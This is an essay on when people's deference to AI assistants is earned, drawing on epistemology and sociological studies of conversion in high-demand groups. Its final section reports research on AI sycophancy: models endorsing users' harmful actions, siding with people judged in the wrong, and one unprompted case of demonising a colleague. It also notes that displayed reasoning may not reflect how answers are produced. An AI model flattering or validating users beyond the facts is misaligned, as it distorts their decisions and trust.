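# How a Conversational Agent Gains Epistemic Authority It Has Not Earned

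## What epistemic authority is and when it is earned

A source has epistemic authority for a person when that person accepts its word on a question in place of their own judgment. A family doctor has it about a patient's rash, and a parent has it about most of what a small child believes. In the 2020s, conversational AI systems also acquired it for many users on nearly every subject.

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman runs a small web shop, and an assistant has repaired its code for eight months. She pastes in the error message, the assistant proposes a change, and the shop works again. One evening she describes a quarrel with her husband, then several older ones, and asks whether she should leave him. The assistant says she should, and by the weekend she has signed a lease on a flat.

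The woman deferred to the assistant when she signed the lease. To defer is to believe or do something because a source says so, rather than on one's own assessment of the reasons. Deference is not bad in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, notes that children rightly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else. Its concern is whether deference leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that are not really the person's own. The woman had already been deferring about code whenever she pasted in a fix without reading it closely, and that was sensible.

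If something went wrong, it was that her deference became a case of unearned authority, not that she took a machine's word. Authority is unearned when a person defers to a source more than the source's reliability on that question, and the person's evidence of that reliability, would justify. The person needs evidence as well as a reliable source. Someone who takes medical advice from a stranger in a bar, not knowing that the stranger is an excellent dermatologist, is relying on a good source for no good reason.

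### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Suppose a patient is worried about a mole because it changed colour, and a doctor says it is harmless. Some philosophers think the doctor's word should replace the worry. Others think the patient should consider both, but give the doctor's word great weight.

The replacement view began in legal philosophy, with Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, the kind that tells people what to do. Raz holds that a legitimate authority gives people reasons that pre-empt their own. For example, a driver who accepts the traffic law stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late. For Raz, the normal way to show that an authority is legitimate is to show that people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

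Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* applied both ideas to belief, and Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, restated them. One is that the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons on the matter rather than just adding to them. The other is that I am entitled to treat someone this way if I judge, using my faculties as well as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. A variant replaces reaching the truth with forming a belief that will survive my own later reflection. Baril, in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, draws out a further condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

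There is a good argument for this seemingly extreme view. Suppose a source makes fewer mistakes than I do on some range of questions, and I give its answers extra weight but still count my own judgment. My error rate then falls to the source's level where I agree with it, but stays at my own higher level where I overrule it. I do as well as the source only if I defer to it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the task is to predict the next colour. Rats come to pick green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People try to match the pattern by guessing green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

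Lackey (2018) makes the fullest case against this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, arguing that an expert is an advisor whose testimony is evidence to be weighed with everything else one knows. Lackey points out that the argument about error rates does not require the expert's word to replace one's own reasons. A person could weigh both and still follow the expert every time, because the expert's word always outweighs their own reasons. There are also better policies than always following the expert, such as doing so except when the expert is obviously wrong.

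Zagzebski argues that an obviously wrong expert stops being an authority. If a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient trusts the belief that nobody should take that many pills more than the belief that this physician is a good guide. But the patient is then weighing the prescription against background knowledge, and replacing one's own reasons with the expert's judgment was supposed to rule that out. Lackey seems right that a person who has really set aside all their own reasons has nothing left with which to notice that an answer is absurd.

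Lackey's other main objection applies directly to chatbots. Zagzebski's entitlement depends on the person's own careful judgment, but a member of a white supremacist group or a cult can carefully judge that the group's teachings hold up better than anything they could work out alone. The group supplied most of the beliefs they use to make that judgment, and the more insular the group, the more reliably its teachings pass the person's scrutiny. Someone who stopped collecting other evidence while they accepted the authority also has very little to fall back on if they later reject it.

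"High-demand group" is a better term than Lackey's "cult" for a group that asks for extensive commitment of belief, time and loyalty. Calling a group a cult already implies that its members are dupes, and it gives an observer little to look for. An observer can find out how much a group asks for without first deciding whether its teachings are false. These groups are useful for understanding chatbots because sociologists and psychologists have watched people in them take a source's word over their own judgment, sometimes at close range and for years.

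The two views are still in dispute. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a hybrid, in which certain epistemic and moral conditions determine whether a person should treat an expert as an authority or as an advisor. Something like this seems plausible. Weighing and replacing come to the same thing when a person has nothing of their own to contribute, as with an unreadable error message, but they differ greatly when the person has a lot to contribute, as with their own marriage. In either case, the source has to be reliable and the person needs some reason to think it is, so a test of earned authority does not depend on resolving the dispute.

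### Whether an AI system can have this standing

Some accounts of authority require the authority to hold beliefs and be able to give its reasons, and on those accounts software may not qualify. Zagzebski's account has no such requirement, and she counts a satellite navigation system as an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems do qualify, because what matters is being in a better position to get at the truth. It borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger on which authority is always relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal. On that definition, the question of whether a chatbot is an authority is incomplete until all four are specified.

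Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, take the opposite side and deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. They work from virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the knower's intellectual abilities and character. Even so, they allow AI systems, including language models, a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary of their paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. The two sides disagree mostly about what the word "expert" should require.

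Assistants often are in the better position. In 2026 they outperform most people on many questions in programming and mathematics, and on much of what someone might otherwise look up in a textbook or ask a professional. A person with no special knowledge who overrules an assistant on such a question will usually end up with a worse answer. Much of the deference people show to chatbots is therefore justified, and Lange is right that blanket scepticism is also a mistake, since it means rejecting better judgments for worse ones.

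Lange nevertheless concludes that few current systems easily meet the standard for an artificial epistemic authority. The standard requires accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when a system no longer deserves their trust. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, because hospitals validate them for one task and clinicians can question an odd result. A general assistant is not limited to a comparably narrow set of tasks.

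Developers build a conversational assistant from a large language model, a neural network that they train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering people. In the common method that Sharma and colleagues describe, developers then collect people's choices between replies and use them to train a preference model, whose scores serve as a reward in training the assistant. Many developers now also generate training examples from written principles, called specifications or constitutions. Human feedback is still central, so training favors, to some extent, replies that people like. Nothing in the process restricts an assistant to subjects on which someone has checked its answers, and it writes as fluently about marriages as about code.

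### What a layperson can check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject can sensibly choose between two people who both claim expertise in it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track record. A chatbot user can get some form of each, but most are weaker evidence than they appear.

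Arguments are the easiest evidence of expertise to get, since an assistant will produce as many as anyone asks for. A user who can check the premises and see that the conclusion follows hardly needs an authority. Usually she can't, so she has to infer expertise from how well the source argues. Goldman thought this could work in a debate where one side keeps rebutting the other and is never rebutted in turn, but a chat normally has no opponent. He also warned that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of expertise, because a coached witness has them too. An assistant is quick and smooth on every subject, so its manner doesn't help the user tell which subjects it is good at.

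The visible "reasoning" that many models print before an answer does not fill the gap. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, review evidence that this text does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. They argue that it makes the system look like something that deliberates. On their account, this makes a chatbot a candidate for deference in a way that a calculator is not, but it is not enough to make people defer, since many people deliberate and would still not be trusted to calculate a dosage.

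This is also a difficulty for Lackey's advisor model. Lackey hopes that a layperson who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains clearly and listens well. Those qualities may be a decent guide to choosing among human experts. But developers train assistants to explain clearly and respond attentively on every topic, so a user who judges by those qualities will consider the assistant an excellent advisor on all of them.

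What about agreement? Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word, and the reason is a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim, X the event that the guru believes it, and Y the event that a follower does. Learning both X and Y should shift a listener's odds on H by the factor

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

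The left-hand fraction measures how strongly the guru's belief alone supports the claim. If the follower always agrees, the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1, so it has no effect. The same is true if the follower agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. A second opinion adds support only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one.

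A user who asks the same assistant her question again therefore learns very little, and a rival assistant trained on much the same text may add less than she expects. The problem is worse when the assistant tends to side with its users, because it then repeats her own opinion back to her, as a guru's followers do.

An assistant holds no licence, and its nearest equivalent to a credential is its scores on published tests, which mostly consist of questions with checkable answers. A source's interests also affect how far it should be trusted. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A gap like that can appear without anyone lying. A chatbot user can know that a company earns money when she comes back, and can reasonably be a little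 warier of answers that make coming back pleasant, but it is much harder for her to tell whether that interest has affected any particular answer.

That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge an expert's record in a subject they don't understand, because they can sometimes check a statement at one time that they couldn't check at another. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to fix a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs after a repair.

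The woman's eight months of working code are a good track record of this kind. But many chatbot answers are never tested this way, either because no occasion arises or because the user doesn't check. Lack and colleagues offer the contrasting example of a washing machine that always underestimates when it will finish. Its owner soon learns to add twenty minutes, because every week the owner sees when it actually finishes. Readers of text summaries get no such regular correction, and Lack and colleagues cite a figure that less than 1 percent of people click through from Google's AI summaries to the source.

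### Four tests, and the opening case

Put together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any piece of deference.

1. Reliability: does the source get questions of this kind right more often than the person would alone?
2. Evidence: does the person have good grounds for thinking so, such as results that they or somebody independent have checked?
3. Scope: does this question fall within the range that those grounds cover?
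4. Correction: if the answer is wrong, will something bring the mistake to light in time, and can the person's own knowledge still change the outcome?

Raz and Zagzebski require reliability, and Goldman requires evidence of it. The other two requirements owe most to Lange, who proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, except in four circumstances: when no one has validated the system in the question's domain, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, and when the person has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lack and colleagues reach a similar view of scope from an everyday example. They say a researcher may let an AI tool summarise articles she has chosen, so long as she understands that it has not verified them or looked for missing ones. The tool's authority covers a draft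 that she will check against the originals.

The assistant has clearly earned its authority on code. Months of results show that it can fix errors the woman could not, and new errors are similar to the ones it has already fixed. When a fix fails, the shop goes down within minutes, and she can undo the change.

The assistant's answer about the marriage fails more clearly on evidence and scope than on reliability. It might have been good, since a model trained on a vast amount of writing about unhappy couples may well give better advice than a tactless friend. But nobody has a settled way of scoring answers to "should I leave him?", and the woman has no grounds for estimating how reliable the assistant is on such questions, because her eight months of evidence concern code. Even a correct answer would fail on evidence and scope.

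It also fails on correction. The assistant had heard one side of several quarrels, typed on a bad evening, while she had years of marriage that never entered the conversation. This clearly fits Lange's last circumstance, yet the replacement view would have her set those years aside. No later event can settle the question as the eclipse does, because she can find out what her life is like after leaving but not what it would have been like had she stayed.

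The four tests do not cover moral understanding. Zagzebski accepts that people can take moral beliefs on authority but holds that they cannot gain moral understanding that way. Baril goes further and suggests that working out one's own view of the most important matters, and knowing one's reasons for it, may be part of living well. If that is right, even a perfectly reliable verdict would not have given the woman everything she needed.

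She could still have used the assistant the way Lackey recommends using any expert. She could have asked what people in her position tend to overlook, or how her husband might describe the same quarrels, and weighed the replies against what she knew. Some of her questions would also have passed the tests outright. For example, there is an answer to how courts where she lives usually divide a business that a couple built together, an assistant is likely to get it right or nearly right, and a lawyer can check it before she signs anything.

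## What field studies found about deference in high-demand groups

A woman can feel entirely sure of her source even when her deference fails all four tests, so the tests do not explain where her confidence came from. Field studies of high-demand groups partly explain it, because a newcomer may find the group's claims absurd at first and organize her life around them a few months later.

### Seven conditions for conversion

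*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) is a study of the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. It uses pseudonyms throughout, calling Moon "Mr. Chang" and his missionary "Miss Lee". She arrived in the Pacific Northwest in 1959, won five committed converts within two years, and moved with them to a city on the West Coast. The researchers observed the group from within between early 1962 and mid-1963, and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest without joining. By the end there were 21 converts, and the researchers had full information on 15.

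Lofland and Stark studied a group whose members believed that God would restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. The two sociologists proposed seven conditions to explain how the members had come to believe this. Each successive condition reduces the number of people who might still convert.

1. **Tension.** The person feels an acute and lasting gap between the life they have and the life they want.
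2. **A religious outlook on problems.** They expect the explanation to come from religion, not from psychiatry or politics.
3. **Seekership.** Conventional churches have disappointed them, and they think of themselves as searching for something better.
4. **A turning point.** They meet the group just as an old course of life has ended or failed, for example after a move, a bankruptcy or a failed examination.
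5. **An affective bond.** A tie of liking or attachment to at least one member forms, or already exists.
6. **Weak outside ties.** Nobody outside the group is close enough to hold them back, or the people who are close do not know what is happening.
7. **Intensive interaction.** They have daily, even hourly, contact with committed members.

The first three conditions concern what a person brings to the group, and the other four concern what happens around the time they meet it. The first six were enough to make what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professed the doctrine. The seventh was also needed to make a total convert, who gave the group their time, money and labour as well. Five people agreed verbally with Miss Lee for many months but committed themselves fully only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others.

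The fifth condition matters most for understanding deference. Converts grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine doubtful or bizarre. Miss Lee recalled how alive she had felt among Chang's followers in Korea when she "could not agree with the message intellectually". A graduate student she converted still had intellectual reservations some weeks after turning his life over to her. He told an observer that she kept answering his questions, so he was beginning to close the holes he had found. Lofland and Stark concluded that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". If they were right, members gained authority over converts before the converts had any reason to think the members were reliable about the end of the world.

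One weakness is that Lofland and Stark built the model from the same few converts whose histories they then found to fit it. They admitted that the model might not generalize.

### Why only two conditions survived

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on a very different group, the Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu. Its American members chanted to a sacred scroll for personal benefits and to bring about a new civilization. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. The study also drew on interviews with 15 core members and on 504 testimonies chosen at random from the movement's newspaper.

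On average, members described three problems in their lives before joining, and 69 percent described a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. These testimonies suggest that converts had been under tension, but people who never join anything have problems too. In a 1957 survey of American adults, roughly 41 percent reported marital problems and 75 percent reported problems raising their children. Some converts discovered their problems only after joining. One man had thought he was "pretty cool" until he had chanted for a while and found out that his life had been "a dead thing". If a group teaches its members to see their old lives as miserable, their accounts of that misery are poor evidence of why they joined.

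Turning points raise the same difficulty. In the 330 testimonies with usable information, 72 percent of converts mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job. But members usually reserved the phrase "turning point" for a moment of heightened faith after they had joined. One young woman said hers came at a convention, when the movement's leader, sitting five seats away, waved and gave her the V sign.

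Only 22 percent of these converts had looked at the world in religious terms or been religious seekers beforehand. Their outside ties did not weaken after they joined. Joining often improved relations with parents and roommates, because members learned from the doctrine to blame themselves for quarrels. The movement also wanted members to keep their friends, since friends were potential recruits.

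Snow and Phillips found that converts had a great deal of contact with members. A friend or relative had recruited 82 percent of the converts, and strangers had recruited only two of the 15 most active members of Snow's local cell. Discussion meetings took place four evenings a week. The recruiter usually became the newcomer's instructor and confidant, answering questions, coming along to meetings and visiting at home to correct the chanting. The movement warned its members that a newcomer who lost touch with the recruiter was likely to drop out.

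Greil and Rudy (1984) then compared ten case studies, including these two, in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* They found bonds with members in eight cases, seekership in six, and weakened outside ties in six. They report intensive interaction in all ten, but their table records no evidence of it for the Mormons, so nine is the safer count.

The two cases without bonds were the Mormons and a group that followed a UFO prophecy. Greil and Rudy discount both, arguing that neither study really observed conversion. They appear to be protecting a rule by redefining its exceptions. They do have some independent support in the UFO case, though, because the researchers who studied that group had already concluded that its recruits shared its general outlook before encountering it.

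The ten cases also help explain the disagreement about outside ties. Ties weakened mainly in groups that the public regarded as deviant and that asked recruits to leave their jobs and families, such as the Unification Church and Hare Krishna. A group that lets recruits keep their ordinary lives has less reason to separate them from other people and gives their friends less to object to.

So bonds and intensive interaction were the only conditions that held up across very different groups. They were also easier to observe. Greil and Rudy trusted converts' memories of events more than their memories of feelings, which seems sensible. A friend can confirm that she took a convert to her first meeting, but nobody can check how desperate the convert felt at the time. Tension and turning points therefore failed for lack of good evidence, not because they were refuted. *Are psychologists aware of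 group psychological abuse?* (2026) still lists periods of transition and a lack of social support among the circumstances that make people receptive.

Intensive interaction is linked to total conversion partly because it is almost part of the definition of a total convert. Anyone who lives with a group and gives it all their spare time will have intensive contact with it. The case for treating contact as a cause therefore depends on the order of events, and Lofland and Stark's observations are useful for this. Members spent 11 months coaxing one woman, the sister of an earlier convert, to leave her own apartment and move in with them. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

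### How many people join, and how many stay

A study that starts with converts cannot show how often recruitment works, because it leaves out the people who came and listened but did not join.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church in Britain. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) and later described how she did the work in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011). After a member asked her to study the movement, she spent about two years securing independent funding and a full membership list from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups of outsiders.

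Barker tracked more than a thousand people who signed up for the movement's residential workshops in and around London during 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got a similar result in the United States. He gave psychological tests to people (104, according to Barker) going through a 21-day sequence of workshops (Galanter, 1980, *Psychological induction into the large-group*). After the first two days, 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined.

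People who agree to spend a weekend with a religious movement are already more willing than most, so the success rate among everyone members approached in the street must have been much lower. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) estimates that the movement probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s. When she said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 in Britain, many indignant listeners contacted the station. Members were easy to see because they spent long hours selling and preaching in public, and people counted converts more readily than defectors. Both the movement, which wanted to look successful, and its opponents, who wanted it to look dangerous, had reason to exaggerate its size.

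### Love bombing

These results came from an environment that members had designed to win people over. When Lofland returned to the movement in the 1970s, he found that recruitment, which had relied on improvised friendships in the early years, had become much more systematic. In one practice, which became known as love bombing, members surrounded newcomers with attention, affection and praise. The Spectator describes guests who were never left alone. Somebody in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

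In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, Galanti (1984), an anthropologist, describes attending a three-day workshop in Northern California under an assumed identity. She expected to see brainwashing techniques and saw none, but she found that members influenced her through subtle, powerful social processes that looked ordinary. The New York Review of Books retells a harsher account by a former member, Chris Edwards, who felt he was "getting high" from the smiling people around him. When he telephoned home, a member put her ear next to his to listen. He was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group.

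Love bombing can be understood as a deliberate way to produce the two surviving conditions quickly. A newcomer comes to feel warmly toward several members and spends almost no time away from them. But a workshop also includes lectures, group activities and separation from home, so observers cannot tell how much of the effect came from praise. To find out, researchers need experiments that vary only the praise. Barker also thinks that outsiders overlooked the appeal of the religious teaching itself, which drew a considerable number of recruits, some presumably because it made sense to them.

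### The dispute over brainwashing

Parents whose children gave up careers to sell flowers for Moon often blamed brainwashing. The journalist Edward Hunter had popularized the word in the early 1950s to describe how Chinese Communists got prisoners and political opponents to cooperate. According to *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, the psychologist Margaret Singer and others later applied the idea to new religions, drawing on academic research into Chinese "thought reform".

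The best-known research was by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through thought reform and had since left China. His 1961 book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, describes eight features of the environment that produced it:

- **Milieu control:** the group controls what people can hear, read and say.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous, as if a higher purpose were at work.
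- **Demand for purity:** the world divides into pure and impure, and members must always strive to be purer.
- **Confession:** members reveal their faults to the group, which gains a hold over them.
- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question, and supposedly scientific as well.
- **Loaded language:** stock phrases bring difficult lines of thought to an end.
- **Doctrine over person:** when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
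- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' may not.

Lifton's features describe an environment but don't measure how often it changes people's minds. Critics of brainwashing theory mostly attacked the claim that such an environment could overpower almost anybody. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, points out that Lifton studied only 40 people and described only 11 in detail. Early research also found that thought reform mostly produced outward compliance, even with physical coercion, which the new religions generally did not use. Singer and others replied that psychological coercion was more effective than physical force. If so, the groups should have been large, but they were not. The Children of God, later called The Family, took in more than 57,000 people over 25 years but had only about 3,000 adult members left.

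The critics also objected to the choice of witnesses. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, observes that supporters of the theory had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. In a deprogramming, people hired by the family typically kidnapped a member and held them until they renounced the faith. Former members who left on their own tended to condemn their groups much less. Richardson adds that deprogrammers taught the theory to the people they held, and counted it as a success when someone came to agree that they had been brainwashed.

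This is a good objection, and it applies to both sides. A convert learns from the group that life before joining was empty, while one who has been deprogrammed learns that life in the group was mind control. Both accounts have some use, but they come from people who have recently accepted someone else's explanation of their own past.

Other arguments on the critics' side are weaker. Richardson is right that the theory suited anxious parents, therapists and rival churches, but denying it suited the groups just as well. He also cites research finding that members often benefited, such as by giving up illegal drugs. That is a reason not to remove them from the groups by force, but people can be happier because they accepted a claim without good evidence.

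Defenders of the theory can respond to the low conversion rate mainly by saying that influence can be strong without being irresistible. Most people who drink never become dependent on alcohol, but it still has a hold on those who do. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* describes programs that combine a new worldview with monitoring by peers, who report back to the organization, and with psychological, social and material sanctions. It says that this combination can make a person highly deployable, which can be true even if the programs don't work on everyone the group tries to recruit.

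The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki made the most careful version of this reply. *Exit Cost Analysis* (Zablocki, 1998) uses brainwashing to help explain why members find it hard to leave, rather than why they join. Brainwashing is one of several things that can raise what he calls exit costs. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go* mentions more ordinary ones, such as having a spouse, children and a home inside the group, and broken ties with friends and family outside it. Zablocki has also argued that high turnover doesn't refute his view, since an organization can lose most of its recruits and still have a stable core of members who find it very hard to leave.

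The defenders also have a point about consent. Members told Galanter that deception brought in about half of new recruits in the peak years of the early 1970s. Someone who does not know which group is hosting the weekend cannot look up its record or ask a friend about it.

The critics seem clearly right that these groups had no technique that worked on most people. The defenders are right that an average over a thousand visitors reveals little about the pressure on the forty who stayed. But to show that the pressure was strong, they would need to know what those forty would have done without it, and nobody assigned people to workshops at random. Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Greil and Rudy think ordinary socialization explains conversion when an organization arranges for it to happen intensively. Galanti, who was much more worried about the groups, described what she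 saw in nearly the same way.

Richardson's entry *Conversion* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* presents recruits as people who weigh alternatives and decide for themselves. Lofland, too, came to recommend studying how people "go about converting themselves". But people can choose freely and still trust a source too much, so their deference can be unearned even when nobody coerced them.

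### Belief, attachment and outside ties

The most secure finding is that most people exposed to these groups do not join. Barker and Galanter, working separately in different countries, each found that about nine in ten people at the workshops did not join. Their figures should not be applied to other sources of influence, but they do show that a practice can fail with nearly everyone and still transform a few people's lives. How many people it transforms depends on how many encounter it.

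Galanter's tests also suggest who the few joiners are. People who stayed past the first two days already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than the early dropouts did. Among those who stayed, the people who eventually joined and those who left later did not differ in their beliefs or in how close they felt to the group, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because only about nine of the original 104 people joined and about twenty dropped out late. But it agrees with what Lofland and Stark saw in the same movement more than fifteen years earlier, and with Greil and Rudy's finding about groups that ask people to give up their former lives. There is no good reason to expect the same pattern in groups like Nichiren Shoshu, which let people keep those lives.

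More studies support the importance of intensive contact, but their designs are weaker because none varied the amount of contact and measured the effect. It is harder still to establish that attachment tends to come before belief. Galanter's tests cannot show which came first, because the people who stayed past the second day already scored higher on both. The best evidence comes from observers who were there early enough to see one without the other. Greil and Rudy cite a study of Hare Krishna which suggests that people may commit to taking part long before they understand or accept the teaching.

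Lofland and Stark also saw the process reverse. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Miss Lee and another member. His wife tried to accept it too, but she came to seem embarrassed, even ashamed, at the meetings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

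## How flattery makes people trust the one who flatters

A sycophantic assistant agrees with its users, praises them or validates their actions more than the facts warrant. That makes it an unlikely authority. People usually defer to a source because it knows something they don't, and an assistant that repeats a user's opinion seems to be deferring to her.

A user can form an opinion herself and still defer to an assistant on whether it is right. Suppose the woman with the web shop had told the assistant that her husband was selfish and that she ought to leave, and it had replied that she was seeing things clearly. She had held that opinion for months without acting on it, presumably because she was unsure, and the assistant told her she was right. A judge who simply accepts one side's argument still has the authority to decide the case. Similarly, if the woman is now surer because the assistant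 said so, she has deferred to it on whether her own judgment was any good.

This counts as deference only if a different answer would also have swayed her, the condition of content-independence that Baril describes. If she would have ignored a "no" and asked again until she got a "yes", she was seeking agreement rather than deferring to the assistant.

People rarely trust a human flatterer's judgment, because they can see what the flatterer wants. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that an employee who flatters a manager does so within a hierarchy they both understand, often in front of colleagues who may laugh at it. An assistant has no rank and no promotion to gain, and the conversation is private. The user may treat it as a helper in one message and an expert in the next, so she can give it orders and still take its approval as a professional opinion.

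### Cases where the assistant leads

The comparison with a judge assumes that the user speaks first. Du and colleagues think AI sycophancy usually works this way, because a model tends to wait for the user's view before agreeing with it. But an assistant can also offer a judgment nobody asked for. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analyzed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user, who tended to apologize too much, wanted help with an email dismissing a colleague. The user expressed no grievance, but ChatGPT portrayed the colleague as a villain and ended with a motivational speech about the user's leadership. Stories like this don't show how often this happens, because they come from people who noticed that something was off, and users who accepted ChatGPT's portrayal would have had no reason to post.

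An assistant can flatter users even while contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a person who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, which means affirming someone's actions, perspective or self-image, whether or not the reply agrees with any particular claim.

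An assistant that flatters people can still change their minds. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of it to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before choosing. The AI gave them 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet after the chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person). They should have ended up further apart if the AI had only confirmed what they already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

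Choices converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts, so participants seem to have picked useful information out of slanted replies. On questions with a right answer, they also became more accurate. An assistant can evidently flatter people and advise them well in the same conversation, and some of the authority it gains that way is earned. Certifying is only part of what assistants do, and it probably matters most when a user asks about her own conduct, because she badly wants a particular answer and the assistant has only her account.

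### From praise to liking

On the usual account, flattery works in three steps. Praise makes people like the flatterer, liking makes the flatterer seem more competent and fair, and people then look less closely at what the flatterer says. Love bombing may have relied on these steps. Experiments that vary only the praise can test the steps.

It is well established that flattery makes people like the flatterer. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier research on ingratiation, the tactics people use to make themselves liked. Ingratiation had only a small effect on performance ratings and a significantly stronger effect on liking. Liking someone may also lead people to judge them as more competent, but this is weak support for the idea that flattery produces serious deference.

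Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, found that impression management tactics sway interview ratings more when the rater is their target than when the rater is an observer. People want to believe good things about themselves, and a compliment means more when it comes from someone with good judgment. A user who wants to keep believing a compliment therefore has a motive to think well of whoever gave it, while a friend reading the same chat does not.

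Recognising that flattery is insincere doesn't fully protect people from it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied compliments that customers could tell were insincere. Customers still came to view the flatterer more positively in the long term, according to the researchers' university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010). The American Marketing Association explains in its summary that people held two attitudes at once. They corrected their considered attitude for the insincerity, but their automatic attitude stayed favourable and had more influence on what followed.

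Computers can produce the same effects. In a small experiment, reported in *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people, about 14 in each group, work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic comments. The people who got insincere praise knew that it had nothing to do with their work. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and regarded the computer more highly than people who got generic comments, and they responded much like those who got sincere praise. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that users rated the flattering computer just as smart as an accurate one, although the researchers had told them that it could not evaluate their answers.

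The third step has the least support. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery and validation made critical information easier to accept, and found none.

### Advice about real quarrels

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download, endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 open requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more than human respondents, whose rate was 39 percent. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47 percent. The other 2,000 items were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers forum users had judged to be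 in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. One of these writers had left trash in a park that had no trash cans, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

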